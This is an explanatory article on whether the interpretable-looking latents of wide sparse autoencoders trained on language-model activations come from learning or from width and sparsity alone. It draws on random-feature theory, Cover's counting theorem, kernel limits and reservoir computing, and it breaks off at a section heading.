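# How Much Apparent Structure in Wide Sparse Dictionaries Comes from Width Alone

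## Sparse autoencoders, width, and the question of what learning adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It turns a list of a few thousand numbers into a list of tens of thousands or more, of which at most a few hundred are nonzero. Researchers then describe an entry by reading the text on which it is nonzero, check whether it tracks a concept they care about, or change its value and see what the model writes. After 2023, SAEs became a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

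These exercises often succeed, and many people take that as evidence that the SAE has found the units in which the larger network works. But a long list of mostly-zero entries has advantages even without training. Someone searching seventy thousand entries for "French text" has a fair chance of finding one that tracks the concept, even if all the entries were generated at random. So it matters how much of the success comes from training and how much from length alone.

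### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, d is 2,304. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer, which helped make the model a common test bed. Much of the work is on layer 12, near the middle.

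Individual coordinates of an activation seldom have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the explanation that most SAE work starts from. On this account, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space, and it holds more features than it has dimensions because the directions overlap. The paper called this superposition.

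In the smallest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition", a tiny network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and recover them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) applied to the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in a pentagon.

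Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so their cosine is 0.31. If one feature is on at strength 1 and its neighbour is off, the reading along the neighbour's direction is still 0.31. If both are on at strength 1, each reading is 1.31. A threshold can filter out the small false readings, but only when few features are on at once.

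A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two directions drawn at random have a typical cosine of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02, so nearly perpendicular directions don't have to be learned. With 160 random directions active at equal strength, though, a reading along any other direction is typically off by √(160/2,304), or about 0.26, which is nearly as large as the pentagon's error. Whether large models use superposition as the toy networks do is a further question, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what generalizes.

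### The autoencoder

If the superposition account holds, an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions out of a long list, and the task is to recover the list. An SAE attempts this with two linear maps and a nonlinearity f between them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has m entries, one for each hidden unit, or latent. Row j of the encoder matrix W_enc is the encoder vector of latent j. It determines, together with a bias, when the latent fires. Column j of W_dec is the decoder vector of latent j, the d numbers that it adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to z_j. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary. In the original design f is a ReLU, and training minimizes

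loss = average over activations of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j )

The squared error pushes the reconstruction toward the activation, the penalty pushes the latents toward zero, and λ sets their relative weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each z_j in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Without that factor, training can reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder vectors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, which leaves only the squared error to minimize. BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch rather than for each input, and JumpReLU learns the thresholds below which latents are set to zero.

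The loss in these versions includes no concepts, labels, or information about how the language model later uses the activation. Any meaning in a latent must therefore be a by-product of sparse reconstruction.

### Width, sparsity and the dimensions that count

An SAE has width m and expansion factor m/d. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an expansion factor of 32, so m = 73,728. Each SAE's two matrices hold about 340 million numbers. They varied L0, or k, the average number of latents active on one input, from 80 to 320. At an L0 of 160, about one latent in 460 fires on a given token.

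An SAE's nominal width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some never fire. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, 65% of the roughly 34 million latents never fired, which leaves about 12 million.

Explained variance measures the reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma's layer 12 reaches 0.85 at an L0 of 160.

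Gao and colleagues point out that comparing reconstruction errors across widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. An infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly, because its decoder vectors would fill the space so densely that one of them would always match the target. Such a dictionary would have no structure at all. They add in a footnote that, with their initialization, an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder is already optimal before training begins. The approach to that limit is very slow, and they doubt it matters at realistic widths. Still, width and training can evidently both reduce reconstruction error, and it remains an open question how much extra width it takes to match the effect of training.

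How much a given width buys depends on how many dimensions the activations really occupy. The usual measure is the participation ratio, or effective dimension:

effective dimension = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Here the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. Oskin (2026) explains in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that the result is d when the variance is equal in all directions and 1 when it all lies along one line. If n eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the result is n, and shrinking one of the n gives a value between n − 1 and n.

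Measured effective dimensions are often very low. At the final layer, Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found 113 out of 512 for Pythia-70m, 19 out of 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 out of 768 for GPT-2 small. Model size does not determine the value, since Oskin trained models of the GPT-2 small class from scratch and found seventy or more at the final layer. Much of the concentration of variance comes from one or two dominant directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements for every layer of Pythia-160M, and in layers 3 to 7 a single direction holds 91 to 93% of the variance, which caps the effective dimension at about 1.2. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct that one direction, ignore the other 767, and still have an explained variance above 0.9.

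Other definitions of effective dimension give quite different results. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses another formula, removes extreme outliers, and reports an effective rank of about 90% of the full dimension for activations in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses. Quemy found that Qwen2.5-7B needs about 71% of its dimensions to keep its next-token predictions close to intact, despite its effective dimension of 19. None of these measurements is from Gemma-2-2B, so its explained variance of 0.85 at layer 12 is hard to interpret without measuring the effective dimension there.

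### The tests that serve as evidence

Because good reconstruction proves little, researchers also rely on four other kinds of test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark suite, standardized the first three.

- Automated interpretability: a language model reads text on which a latent fires and writes a description, and then a language model with only the description in hand guesses which new samples make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of the guesses, and since Korznikov and colleagues used 50 firing and 50 silent samples per latent, blind guessing earns 0.5.
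- Sparse probing: for a labelled concept such as sentiment or language, the evaluator picks the one latent, or the few latents, whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. A linear classifier then predicts the concept from those latents alone, and its accuracy is the score.
- Causal editing: the RAVEL benchmark takes a fact such as "Paris is in France", trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy over from "Tokyo", and lets the model continue from the edited activation. The score averages success at changing the target attribute (Paris is now in Japan) with success at leaving the others alone (people there still speak French).
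- Steering: the experimenter adds a decoder vector to the activations, or holds its latent at an unnaturally high value, and reads what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it fails completely on the target attribute and succeeds completely on the others. A score of 0.6 is therefore only about 0.1 better than making no change.

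The tests also differ in how much selection they involve. Sparse probing picks the best latent in the whole dictionary, RAVEL trains a mask over all of them, and a steering demonstration usually starts with someone searching for a promising latent. All of these can benefit from a larger pool. The automated interpretability score is usually an average over randomly drawn latents, so a few that score well by chance among 73,728 barely change it.

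### Latents against neurons

The most natural comparison for an SAE is with the network's own neurons. Templeton and colleagues made this comparison for Claude 3 Sonnet, using the smallest of their three SAEs, which had about a million latents. They drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random, had a stronger model describe each one and predict its activity on held-out text, and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. For 82% of the latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, which suggests that most latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

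This is good evidence that the latents are easier to describe than neurons, but much weaker evidence that dictionary training made them so, because the two groups differ in at least three ways. The SAE has about a million units, fewer than 300 of them (around one in 3,500) are active on an average token, and it had its own training in addition to the network's. A unit that fires so rarely may be easier to describe whatever its direction, since the description has less text to cover. The correlation result doesn't separate these differences either, because a random direction isn't tied to any particular neuron and would probably pass that test too.

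The comparison lacks a third group of units, taken from a random expansion with the same width and sparsity. If those units had scored like the neurons, training would explain the difference between the neurons and the latents, but if they had scored like the latents, width and sparsity would explain it.

### Where a good score can come from

If a latent in Gemma's dictionary fires almost only on French text and does well on every test, at least five things could have produced it.

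A latent that appears to detect French could have several explanations. Gemma may have learned to represent French as a direction. The difference could also come from the data, because French text consists of different tokens from English text. Even a network with random weights therefore gives the two different activations, and SAEs do find describable latents in such networks. The explanation people usually have in mind is that the SAE's own training turned a latent toward the French direction. The sparse nonlinearity could also contribute, because a high threshold on almost any direction yields a unit that fires only on the inputs furthest along it, and those inputs may well resemble each other. Finally, the number of candidates matters, because the best of 73,728 units will look good on French even when the typical one does not.

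Any real score reflects several of these. Researchers separate them by randomizing one part of the setup and measuring how far the score falls.

| Control | What is random | Source it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained dictionary | Encoder and decoder, at the same width and L0 | Trained dictionary | Trained network, data, nonlinearity, number of candidates |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors; thresholds and decoder still learn | The learned choice of what each latent fires on | Learned decoder and thresholds, trained network, data, nonlinearity, number of candidates |
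| Frozen decoder | Decoder vectors; the encoder still learns | The learned dictionary directions | Learned encoder, trained network, data, nonlinearity, number of candidates |
| SAE on an untrained network | The weights of the network under study | Trained network | Data, trained dictionary, nonlinearity, number of candidates |
| Random steering direction | The vector added, at the same length | Trained dictionary; also the choice among candidates, if the experimenter draws only one | The trained network's response to any push of that size |
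| Random labels | Which examples carry the concept label | Any real link between concept and activation, whether from network, data or dictionary | Number of candidates, and the classifier's freedom to fit |

Some of these controls leave more room for learning than their names suggest. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so it does not give a no-learning baseline for those two tests, and freezing the encoder is the stricter control. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs come close to fully trained ones on several tests. One of their controls was a soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. Such a vector can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start,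 nearly thirty times the typical overlap of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

Replacing a trained network with an untrained one removes the learned content and also changes the shape of the activation distribution. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, one direction holds over 90% of the variance after training, while the top direction in randomly initialized copies holds only 4 or 5%. A difference in SAE scores between the trained and untrained networks could therefore come from the shape of the distribution.

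Steering with a random direction can also change a model's output. Quemy steered GPT-2 small's final layer with vectors of equal length and measured how far the predictions moved. Random directions moved them about five times as far as the directions of highest variance did, so showing that a direction changes the output does not distinguish it from a random one.

Control tasks with random labels can show how much of a classifier's accuracy is possible without meaningful labels. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), linear classifiers predicted a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on) from Gemma-2-2B's activations with an accuracy of 0.94 at the bottom of the network and 0.96 halfway up. Subtracting the reported margin over a control task with arbitrary labels gives control accuracies of about 0.81 at the bottom and 0.40 halfway up. The two inflection scores are therefore nearly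 equal, but most of the score at the bottom was possible without any linguistic content in the labels.

Some metrics fail such checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs on the image model CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Two of the metrics hardly change when these baselines replace the trained SAEs, and another, CKNNA, is higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

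No row of the table changes only the number of candidates, m. To do that, an experimenter has to vary m in an untrained dictionary.

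## What a linear readout gains from random features

A direct way to see the effect of width alone is to train a classifier on an untrained dictionary. An experimenter passes activations through a fixed random matrix and a nonlinearity, then fits one weight to each of the m resulting features. This classifier, called a linear readout, is the only trained part, as in reservoir computing. Unlike a sparse probe, it combines all m features.

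A linear readout can do surprisingly well on random features, even though they contain nothing learned. Some of that success comes only from the number of features, and the rest reflects real information that was already available from the raw activations.

### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can produce

Take n points in a space of m dimensions and label each one plus or minus. There are 2^n ways to do this. A labelling is linearly separable if some hyperplane through the origin has every plus point on one side and every minus point on the other. The information theorist Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that the number of separable labellings is

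C(n, m) = 2 · Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} (n−1 choose i)

The formula holds when the points are in general position, which means that every subset of at most m points is linearly independent. The count doesn't otherwise depend on where the points lie. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings.

Cover's proof, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines, adds the points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the first n points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny rotation then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a point uses up one dimension, so C(n, m−1) labellings extend both ways, and

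C(n+1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m−1)

Every labelling of n points is separable with m features as long as n is at most m. At n = 2m, exactly half are, because the formula sums the first m of the 2m entries in a symmetric row of Pascal's triangle. This halfway point is 4,608 tokens for the 2,304 raw coordinates of a Gemma-2-2B activation and 147,456 tokens for 73,728 latents. The separable share falls abruptly around it. By the large-sample approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, more than 99.99% of labellings are separable with 1% fewer points than 147,456, and fewer than 0.01% are with 1% more.

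Suppose a probing experiment uses 5,000 labelled tokens. On the raw activations, fewer than two in 100 million possible labellings are linearly separable, so a perfect fit would be informative. On 73,728 features in general position, every labelling is separable, including one made by coin flips.

Top-k features don't quite meet Cover's condition of general position. A latent that never fires on the sample adds no dimension, and latents that fire on only a handful of tokens easily leave some subsets of points linearly dependent. Fewer labellings are separable when general position fails (*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, 2026), so 147,456 is an upper bound for a sparse dictionary. Real text also breaks the condition because two tokens with identical preceding text have identical activations, which no expansion can separate. Neither problem matters much at 5,000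 tokens, which is far below the upper bound.

### Why the nonlinearity matters

All of the extra capacity comes from the nonlinearity. Without it, the features are Wx for some m × d matrix W, and a readout with weights v computes

v · (Wx) = (Wᵀv) · x

If the random features are linear in the input, a linear readout on them is equivalent to a linear readout on the original d numbers. The 73,728 features have rank at most 2,304, and *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains that Cover's formula uses the subspace's dimension when the points lie in a subspace. The halfway point, at which half of all two-class labelings are linearly separable, therefore stays at 4,608 points.

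A linear readout can do worse on too few random linear features than on the raw inputs. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, consider a target that is a linear function of d-dimensional Gaussian inputs. With d/2 or fewer random linear features, the best possible readout almost certainly misses at least a quarter of the target's variance, because the target direction is unlikely to lie near the subspace the features span.

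Separating a training set also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on new examples. A readout that perfectly fits the results of 5,000 coin flips will be right about half the time on the next 5,000. Cover's theorem applies only to a fixed set of points. Accuracy on new tokens depends on whether tokens with similar features tend to have the same label, and the random expansion affects which tokens have similar features.

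### Random features approximate a fixed kernel

A natural measure of similarity between two activations x and y is the average product of their features:

K_m(x, y) = (1/m) · Σ_j f(w_j · x) f(w_j · y)

The encoder vectors w_j are independent draws from one distribution, so every term has the same expected value, k(x, y). The average of m terms is within about c/√m of k(x, y), where c is a constant that depends on the features. The function k, called a kernel, depends on the nonlinearity and the distribution of the weights, but not on the particular draw or the data.

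Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned this into a practical method, replacing slow kernel computations with a linear readout. Their features are cosines and sines of random projections, and they prove that for any one pair of inputs

probability(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Dε²/2)

where D is the number of random directions. With D = 73,728, a pair's similarity lands within 0.01 of the kernel with a probability of about 95%. Applying the bound to all 12.5 million pairs among 5,000 tokens still keeps every one of them within 0.024, again with 95% probability. Rahimi and Recht also give a guarantee for every possible pair in a bounded region, but it needs D to grow in proportion to d/ε², and at d = 2,304 and ε = 0.1 it gives no information about a dictionary this wide.

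The kernel matters because the predictions of ridge regression, a common readout, depend on the features only through it. Ridge regression minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two sets of features give the same ridge predictions on a batch, for every possible target, exactly when their matrices of pairwise products are equal. So once K_m is close to k, a new random draw of features gives nearly the same readout.

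Deshpande's result also limits what a good readout can show about a trained SAE. Rotating the space of latents mixes each latent with thousands of others but leaves every pairwise product, and therefore the ridge predictions, unchanged. A readout over all the latents would score the same after the rotation, even if every latent had a clear meaning before it and none did afterwards.

### The ReLU kernel as a baseline

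For ReLU features with Gaussian weights, Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out the kernel exactly. If θ is the angle between x and y, twice the average product converges to

k(x, y) = (1/π) ‖x‖ ‖y‖ ( sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ )

For vectors of length 1, the ReLU kernel equals 1 at an angle of 0°, 0.61 at 60°, 0.32 at 90° and 0 at 180°. The ordinary inner product is 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 at the same angles. Because the ReLU kernel is a smooth function of the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, an untrained ReLU expansion can only reshape similarities already present in the raw activations.

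That can be enough to compete with learned features. One of Cho and Saul's tests was to tell whether a white region in a small image is convex. The best of their many kernels, some of which imitate several random layers, had an error rate of 17.15%, against 18.63% for a deep belief network, a kind of trained network that was a leading method at the time. Picking the best of many kernels exaggerates the margin, but an infinitely wide network with random hidden weights was at least competitive.

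Kernel regression on the raw activations gives the score that an infinitely wide untrained ReLU dictionary would get. This score is a useful baseline for SAEs because it doesn't depend on a particular draw of random weights. As an untrained dictionary gets wider, the score of its ridge readout converges to this baseline. If a readout over a trained SAE's latents does not beat the baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that the dictionary learned anything from training.

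Sparse features approach their limit much more slowly, and the formula above does not apply to them. Only latents that fire on both inputs contribute to the similarity estimate. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents with an L0 of 160, two perpendicular activations share an average of 160²/73,728, or about 0.35, active latents. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.5 share about 12, assuming Gaussian encoder vectors. A random count with an average of 12 typically varies by 3 or 4, so the estimated similarity is off by around 30%. The error still shrinks as 1/√m if the fraction of active latents stays the same.

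Rahimi and Recht also tested a sparse kind of random feature. They laid P random grids over the input space and recorded which cell of each grid an input fell into, so exactly P features were active for each input. On a dataset of forest types with 54 input variables, 50 grids gave a test error of 2.2%, the same as an exact kernel machine, while 5,000 random directions with cosines and sines gave 11.6%. On a census dataset the errors were close, at 15.3% for grids and 14.9% for random directions. They attribute the difference to locality, because two inputs share a cell only if they are close together, which helps when the right answer depends on near neighbours. Top-k latents are local in a looser sense, since each fires only on inputs far along its direction. Sparsity could therefore help a readout on some concepts even with random directions, though the forest dataset's 54 variables are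 far fewer than 2,304.

### How many features are enough

Early analyses suggested that a random expansion needs about as many features as training examples, n, to match the full kernel method. In *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, Rudi and Rosasco (2016) lowered this to about √n log n. With that many features, ridge regression has the same worst-case guarantee as the full kernel method, an excess error that shrinks as 1/√n.

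Without its constant factor, √n log n is about 600 for 5,000 labelled tokens and about 14,000 for a million. It reaches 73,728 only at around 19 million tokens. For most probing datasets, then, a few thousand random features should do about as well as an SAE-sized random expansion.

The theorem assumes bounded, continuous features, bounded labels (or labels whose noise is rarely large), squared error, and a best predictor that lies in the kernel's function space. Top-k features violate continuity, because a latent drops to zero when another displaces it from the top k. Given how slowly their similarities converge, they probably need more width than these figures suggest. The guarantee is also relative to the best predictor in the kernel's function space, so if no function there predicts the concept well, a readout that matches the kernel will also predict it poorly.

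On easier problems the full kernel method learns faster, and matching it may take more random features, in one case as many as there are examples. Rudi and Rosasco show that sampling the features to suit the data reduces this number, in the most favourable case to a constant that does not grow with n. One plausible benefit of learning an encoder is therefore the same accuracy with far fewer latents.

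### The polynomial limit

Any reasonable function of an activation splits into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. If the activations are isotropic (they vary equally in all directions), the variances of these parts add up to the function's variance. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) uses this to work out what a readout over random features can fit with unlimited data. If the width lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either end, the readout fits the part of the target with degree up to ℓ and misses the rest. Between d and d², for example, it fits nothing beyond the linear part.

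This is mostly because there are far more quadratic terms than features. With d = 2,304, there are d(d+1)/2, or about 2.66 million, different quadratic terms. A set of 73,728 features spans at most 73,728 dimensions, less than 3% of that number, and random directions don't tend to favour the terms that a given target needs.

Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated this with a target that adds the squares of half the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the other half. In simulations with d between 20 and 100, the readout over random ReLU features did no better than predicting a constant. They shifted the ReLU by 0.5 because an unshifted ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even one, so it has no components of odd degree above one.

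Gemma's d² is about 5.3 million, 72 times the width of the dictionary. That width, 73,728, is about d to the power 1.45, near the middle of the range where a linear readout can learn only the linear part. Getting quadratic terms from random features would require an expansion factor in the thousands instead of 32. On isotropic activations, an untrained dictionary of this size should therefore add almost nothing to an ordinary linear probe on the 2,304 raw numbers.

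Widening the expansion further would not help without more labels. In the same paper, Ghorbani and colleagues prove a matching limit for infinitely wide expansions, where a kernel method of this type trained on between d and d² examples can fit at most the linear part of the target function. A set of 5,000 tokens is about d to the power 1.1, which falls in this range. Learning a generic quadratic concept would take millions of labelled tokens.

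A linear readout may do worse on sparse random features than on the raw activations. Consider a unit that fires on one input in 460 because its threshold is high. If its input is Gaussian, only about 1.3% of the variance of its output is linear in the activation, compared with 73% for an ordinary ReLU unit. The rest is noise when the target is linear. With 32 units per input dimension, the combined linear signal has about 0.44 times the variance of the noise, so the readout can recover roughly 0.44/1.44, or 30%, of a linear target. An ordinary ReLU expansion of the same width recovers about 99%. This rough calculation assumes isotropic activations and a fixed threshold, but it suggests how much linear information a top-k step can lose when the encoder is untrained.

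The theorem assumes that d is large, that encoder vectors are random unit vectors, and that activations lie uniformly on a sphere. The last assumption is the most concerning. The part of the theorem that sets the limit allows almost any activation function, even one that changes with d, so it covers units with high thresholds. It does not strictly cover top-k, because whether a latent fires depends on the other latents, but this hardly matters on isotropic inputs, where the k-th largest of 73,728 values is nearly the same for every input.

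The limit also concerns squared error, while probes are usually scored by accuracy. Suppose a concept is present exactly when the activation lies far enough along one direction. If the concept is rare, a linear function captures little of the variance of that yes-or-no label, yet a linear probe on the raw activations with the right threshold classifies every token correctly, without an expansion.

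### A single neuron that random features cannot copy

Yehudai and Shamir's main theorem is about a target that consists of just one ReLU neuron, with Gaussian inputs. To bring the squared error down to 1/50, a readout over random features needs either exponentially many features or exponentially large weights:

(number of features) × (largest readout weight) ≥ exp(c·d) / (200 d⁴)

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. Gradient descent can learn a neuron of this kind easily if it is free to change the neuron's own weights.

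This result applies directly to top-k features because it covers any function of the random projections, including functions that compare them with each other. It is also closely relevant to SAEs, since each latent in a ReLU SAE is a single ReLU neuron. Training can align one latent with the right direction, but a random expansion has to combine many neurons with wrong directions to produce the same function.

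But the theorem requires a very accurate approximation. The target neuron's weight vector has length d³, about 12 billion for Gemma, so its input varies on that scale while the squared error has to stay below 1/50. A rougher approximation could still need few random features. And because c is unknown, the bound doesn't give a specific width for d = 2,304. The theorem is good evidence that learning an encoder can matter enormously in principle, but weak evidence about how much it matters for a probe that only has to beat 90% accuracy.

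The same mathematics describes lazy training, in which the hidden weights of a very wide network barely move. Researchers developed much of this theory to find out whether such networks can explain the success of deep learning.

### When activations have few effective dimensions

Real activations are far from isotropic, and this could rescue the random expansion. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, analysed inputs with d₀ signal directions of variance r² and a variance of 1 in all the others. The target depends only on the signal directions. In this model the polynomial limit still holds, but with d replaced by

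d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

At a width of 73,728, a linear readout can fit quadratic terms when d_eff is well below 271, and cubic terms when d_eff is well below 42.

Ghorbani and colleagues checked the idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 images of clothing with 784 pixels each. A readout over 321,126 random features was about as accurate as a trained network with 4,096 hidden units, and both beat a purely linear fit. That width is below 784², so on isotropic data the random features should have done no better than the linear fit. Most of the variance in images lies in their coarse, low-frequency patterns, as does most of the information that distinguishes a shirt from a shoe. When they added noise to the fine detail, which made the images more nearly isotropic, the random features lost accuracy quickly and the trained network lost much less.

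The low effective dimensions that Quemy measured, such as 19 for the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, are participation ratios, which can differ widely from d_eff. With 20 directions of variance 100 among 2,304, for example, d_eff is 23 while the participation ratio is 91. Quemy's figures therefore don't establish that random features can fit cubic functions of that layer's activations.

The larger problem is the assumption that the target depends only on the high-variance directions. This holds reasonably well for pictures of clothing but looks doubtful for language models, since Qwen2.5-7B's predictions depend on far more than 19 dimensions. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, nearly every random feature would respond mainly to the single dominant direction. A concept stored in the other dimensions would gain nothing from the low effective dimension, and the dominant direction would interfere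 with it. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in all directions would remove the interference, but it would also make them isotropic, the case where the polynomial limit is strictest.

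## Random expansions in reservoir computing and in the brain

Engineers and neuroscientists studied untrained expansions long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In reservoir computing, engineers feed a changing signal into a random network and train only a linear readout. Neuroscientists study circuits that pass a signal from a few neurons to many, sometimes through wiring that looks random. Both fields have worked out some of what width provides without learning and where learned weights do better.

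### Reservoirs

A reservoir is a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) with fixed random weights. At each time step its N units combine the new input u with their own previous state x:

x(n+1) = f( W_in u(n+1) + W x(n) )

y(n+1) = W_out x(n+1)

W_in and W keep their random starting values. Training fits only W_out, using linear regression from the recorded states to the desired outputs. If W is zero, the state depends only on the current input. If the nonlinearity is also top-k, the reservoir becomes the encoder of an untrained dictionary.

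Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, called this design an echo state network because the state is a kind of echo of the input's history. For this to work, the network has to forget its starting state. Jaeger scaled W until its largest eigenvalue was below 1 in absolute value, which was enough in every experiment he had run. His proof requires the stricter condition that the largest singular value is below 1.

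One of Jaeger's examples is a network of 100 units in which each internal weight is zero with a probability of 95%, and otherwise +0.4 or −0.4. He drove it with the wave sin(n/5), trained the readout to produce ½ sin⁷(n/5), and got a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ in testing. The task is easier than it looks, because the seventh power of a sine wave is a sum of four sine waves, at one, three, five and seven times the original frequency. A random nonlinear network driven by a sine wave produces all four, in a different mixture at each unit, and the regression can combine these mixtures to fit the target. Still, Jaeger did not have to design or train any unit to compute seventh powers.

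Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002) arrived at the same idea independently, using simulated spiking neurons. In *Real-time computing without stable states* they called it the liquid state machine and proved that it has universal computing power under idealized conditions. *Computational Models for Generic Cortical* adds that "found" circuits, which weren't built for their task, tend to compute well if they are large and complex enough and their units are diverse enough.

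In *Harnessing nonlinearity*, Jaeger and Haas (2004) used a reservoir to predict a chaotic time series 2,400 times more accurately than the best earlier techniques. Those techniques were not trained recurrent networks of the same size, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random width and how much from an easier training method.

### A limit on total capacity

For a reservoir, there is an exact statement of what width buys. Take any target z that is a function of the input history, fit the best linear readout ŷ, and compute its capacity:

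C(z) = 1 − (average of (z − ŷ)²) / (average of z²)

A capacity of 1 means that the readout reproduces the target exactly, and 0 means that it recovers none of it. In a complete set of orthogonal targets, the product of any two targets averages to zero, and any other function of the input history can be built from the set. The capacities over such a set add up to at most the number of states, as *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) explains. If some states are linear combinations of others, only the linearly independent ones count.

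The proof is short:

1. Recombine the N linearly independent states into N new ones, e₁ to e_N, that are orthogonal to each other and have an average square of 1. A linear readout can produce the same functions from either set.
2. Scale each target z_l to an average square of 1. The best readout then has a capacity of Σ_i ⟨z_l, e_i⟩², where the angle brackets stand for the average product.
3. Add this up over all targets, one state at a time. For a single e_i, the terms are its squared coordinates along perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras they add up to at most its squared length, which is 1.
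4. N states therefore contribute at most N.

The total equals N if the set of targets is complete and the states depend only on the input history. The proof doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so training can't raise the limit. A random network and a trained one have the same total if they have the same number of linearly independent states.

A case without memory is small enough to work out by hand. Let the input u be a random number between −1 and 1, and let two units compute ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u). Their difference is u and their sum is |u|, so a linear readout can produce any linear combination of u and |u|. Its capacity for the linear target is 1. The function |u| adds another 1, of which 0.75 goes to a constant, 0.23 to the quadratic target and 0.02 to higher degrees. A third unit that computes ReLU(2u) would add nothing, because its output is twice the first unit's.

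The random weights and the nonlinearity determine which functions receive the capacity. In a linear reservoir, all of it goes to recalling past inputs, and *OpenPRC* (2026) gives N as the limit for this memory capacity too. The review *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) notes that in practice memory capacity often levels off at or below N. A nonlinear reservoir uses some of its capacity for nonlinear functions of past inputs, which leaves less for recall. With tanh units and no bias, though, reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every state. If the inputs are also symmetric around zero, the readout has no capacity for even functions, such as the product of two past inputs, at any width.

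The scale of the random weights also matters. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) maps the capacity of echo state networks as the input strength and the largest eigenvalue of W vary. It finds a linear and a nonlinear regime, and the boundary between them sharpens as N grows. An experimenter who widens an untrained baseline should also check its scaling, since a poor score may mean the network is in the wrong regime.

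Because the total capacity is the same for so many systems, it can't predict how well one will do on a task. The distribution of capacity over functions is more useful, and *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory* finds that it correlates with performance on tasks of varying complexity. The paper on phase transitions also stresses that capacity has to be measured on new data. On the training data, a regression with N features and T examples fits about N/T of the variance of an unrelated target. A 1,000-unit reservoir trained on 10,000 steps therefore appears to have a capacity of 0.1 for pure noise.

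### Separating inputs without separating noise

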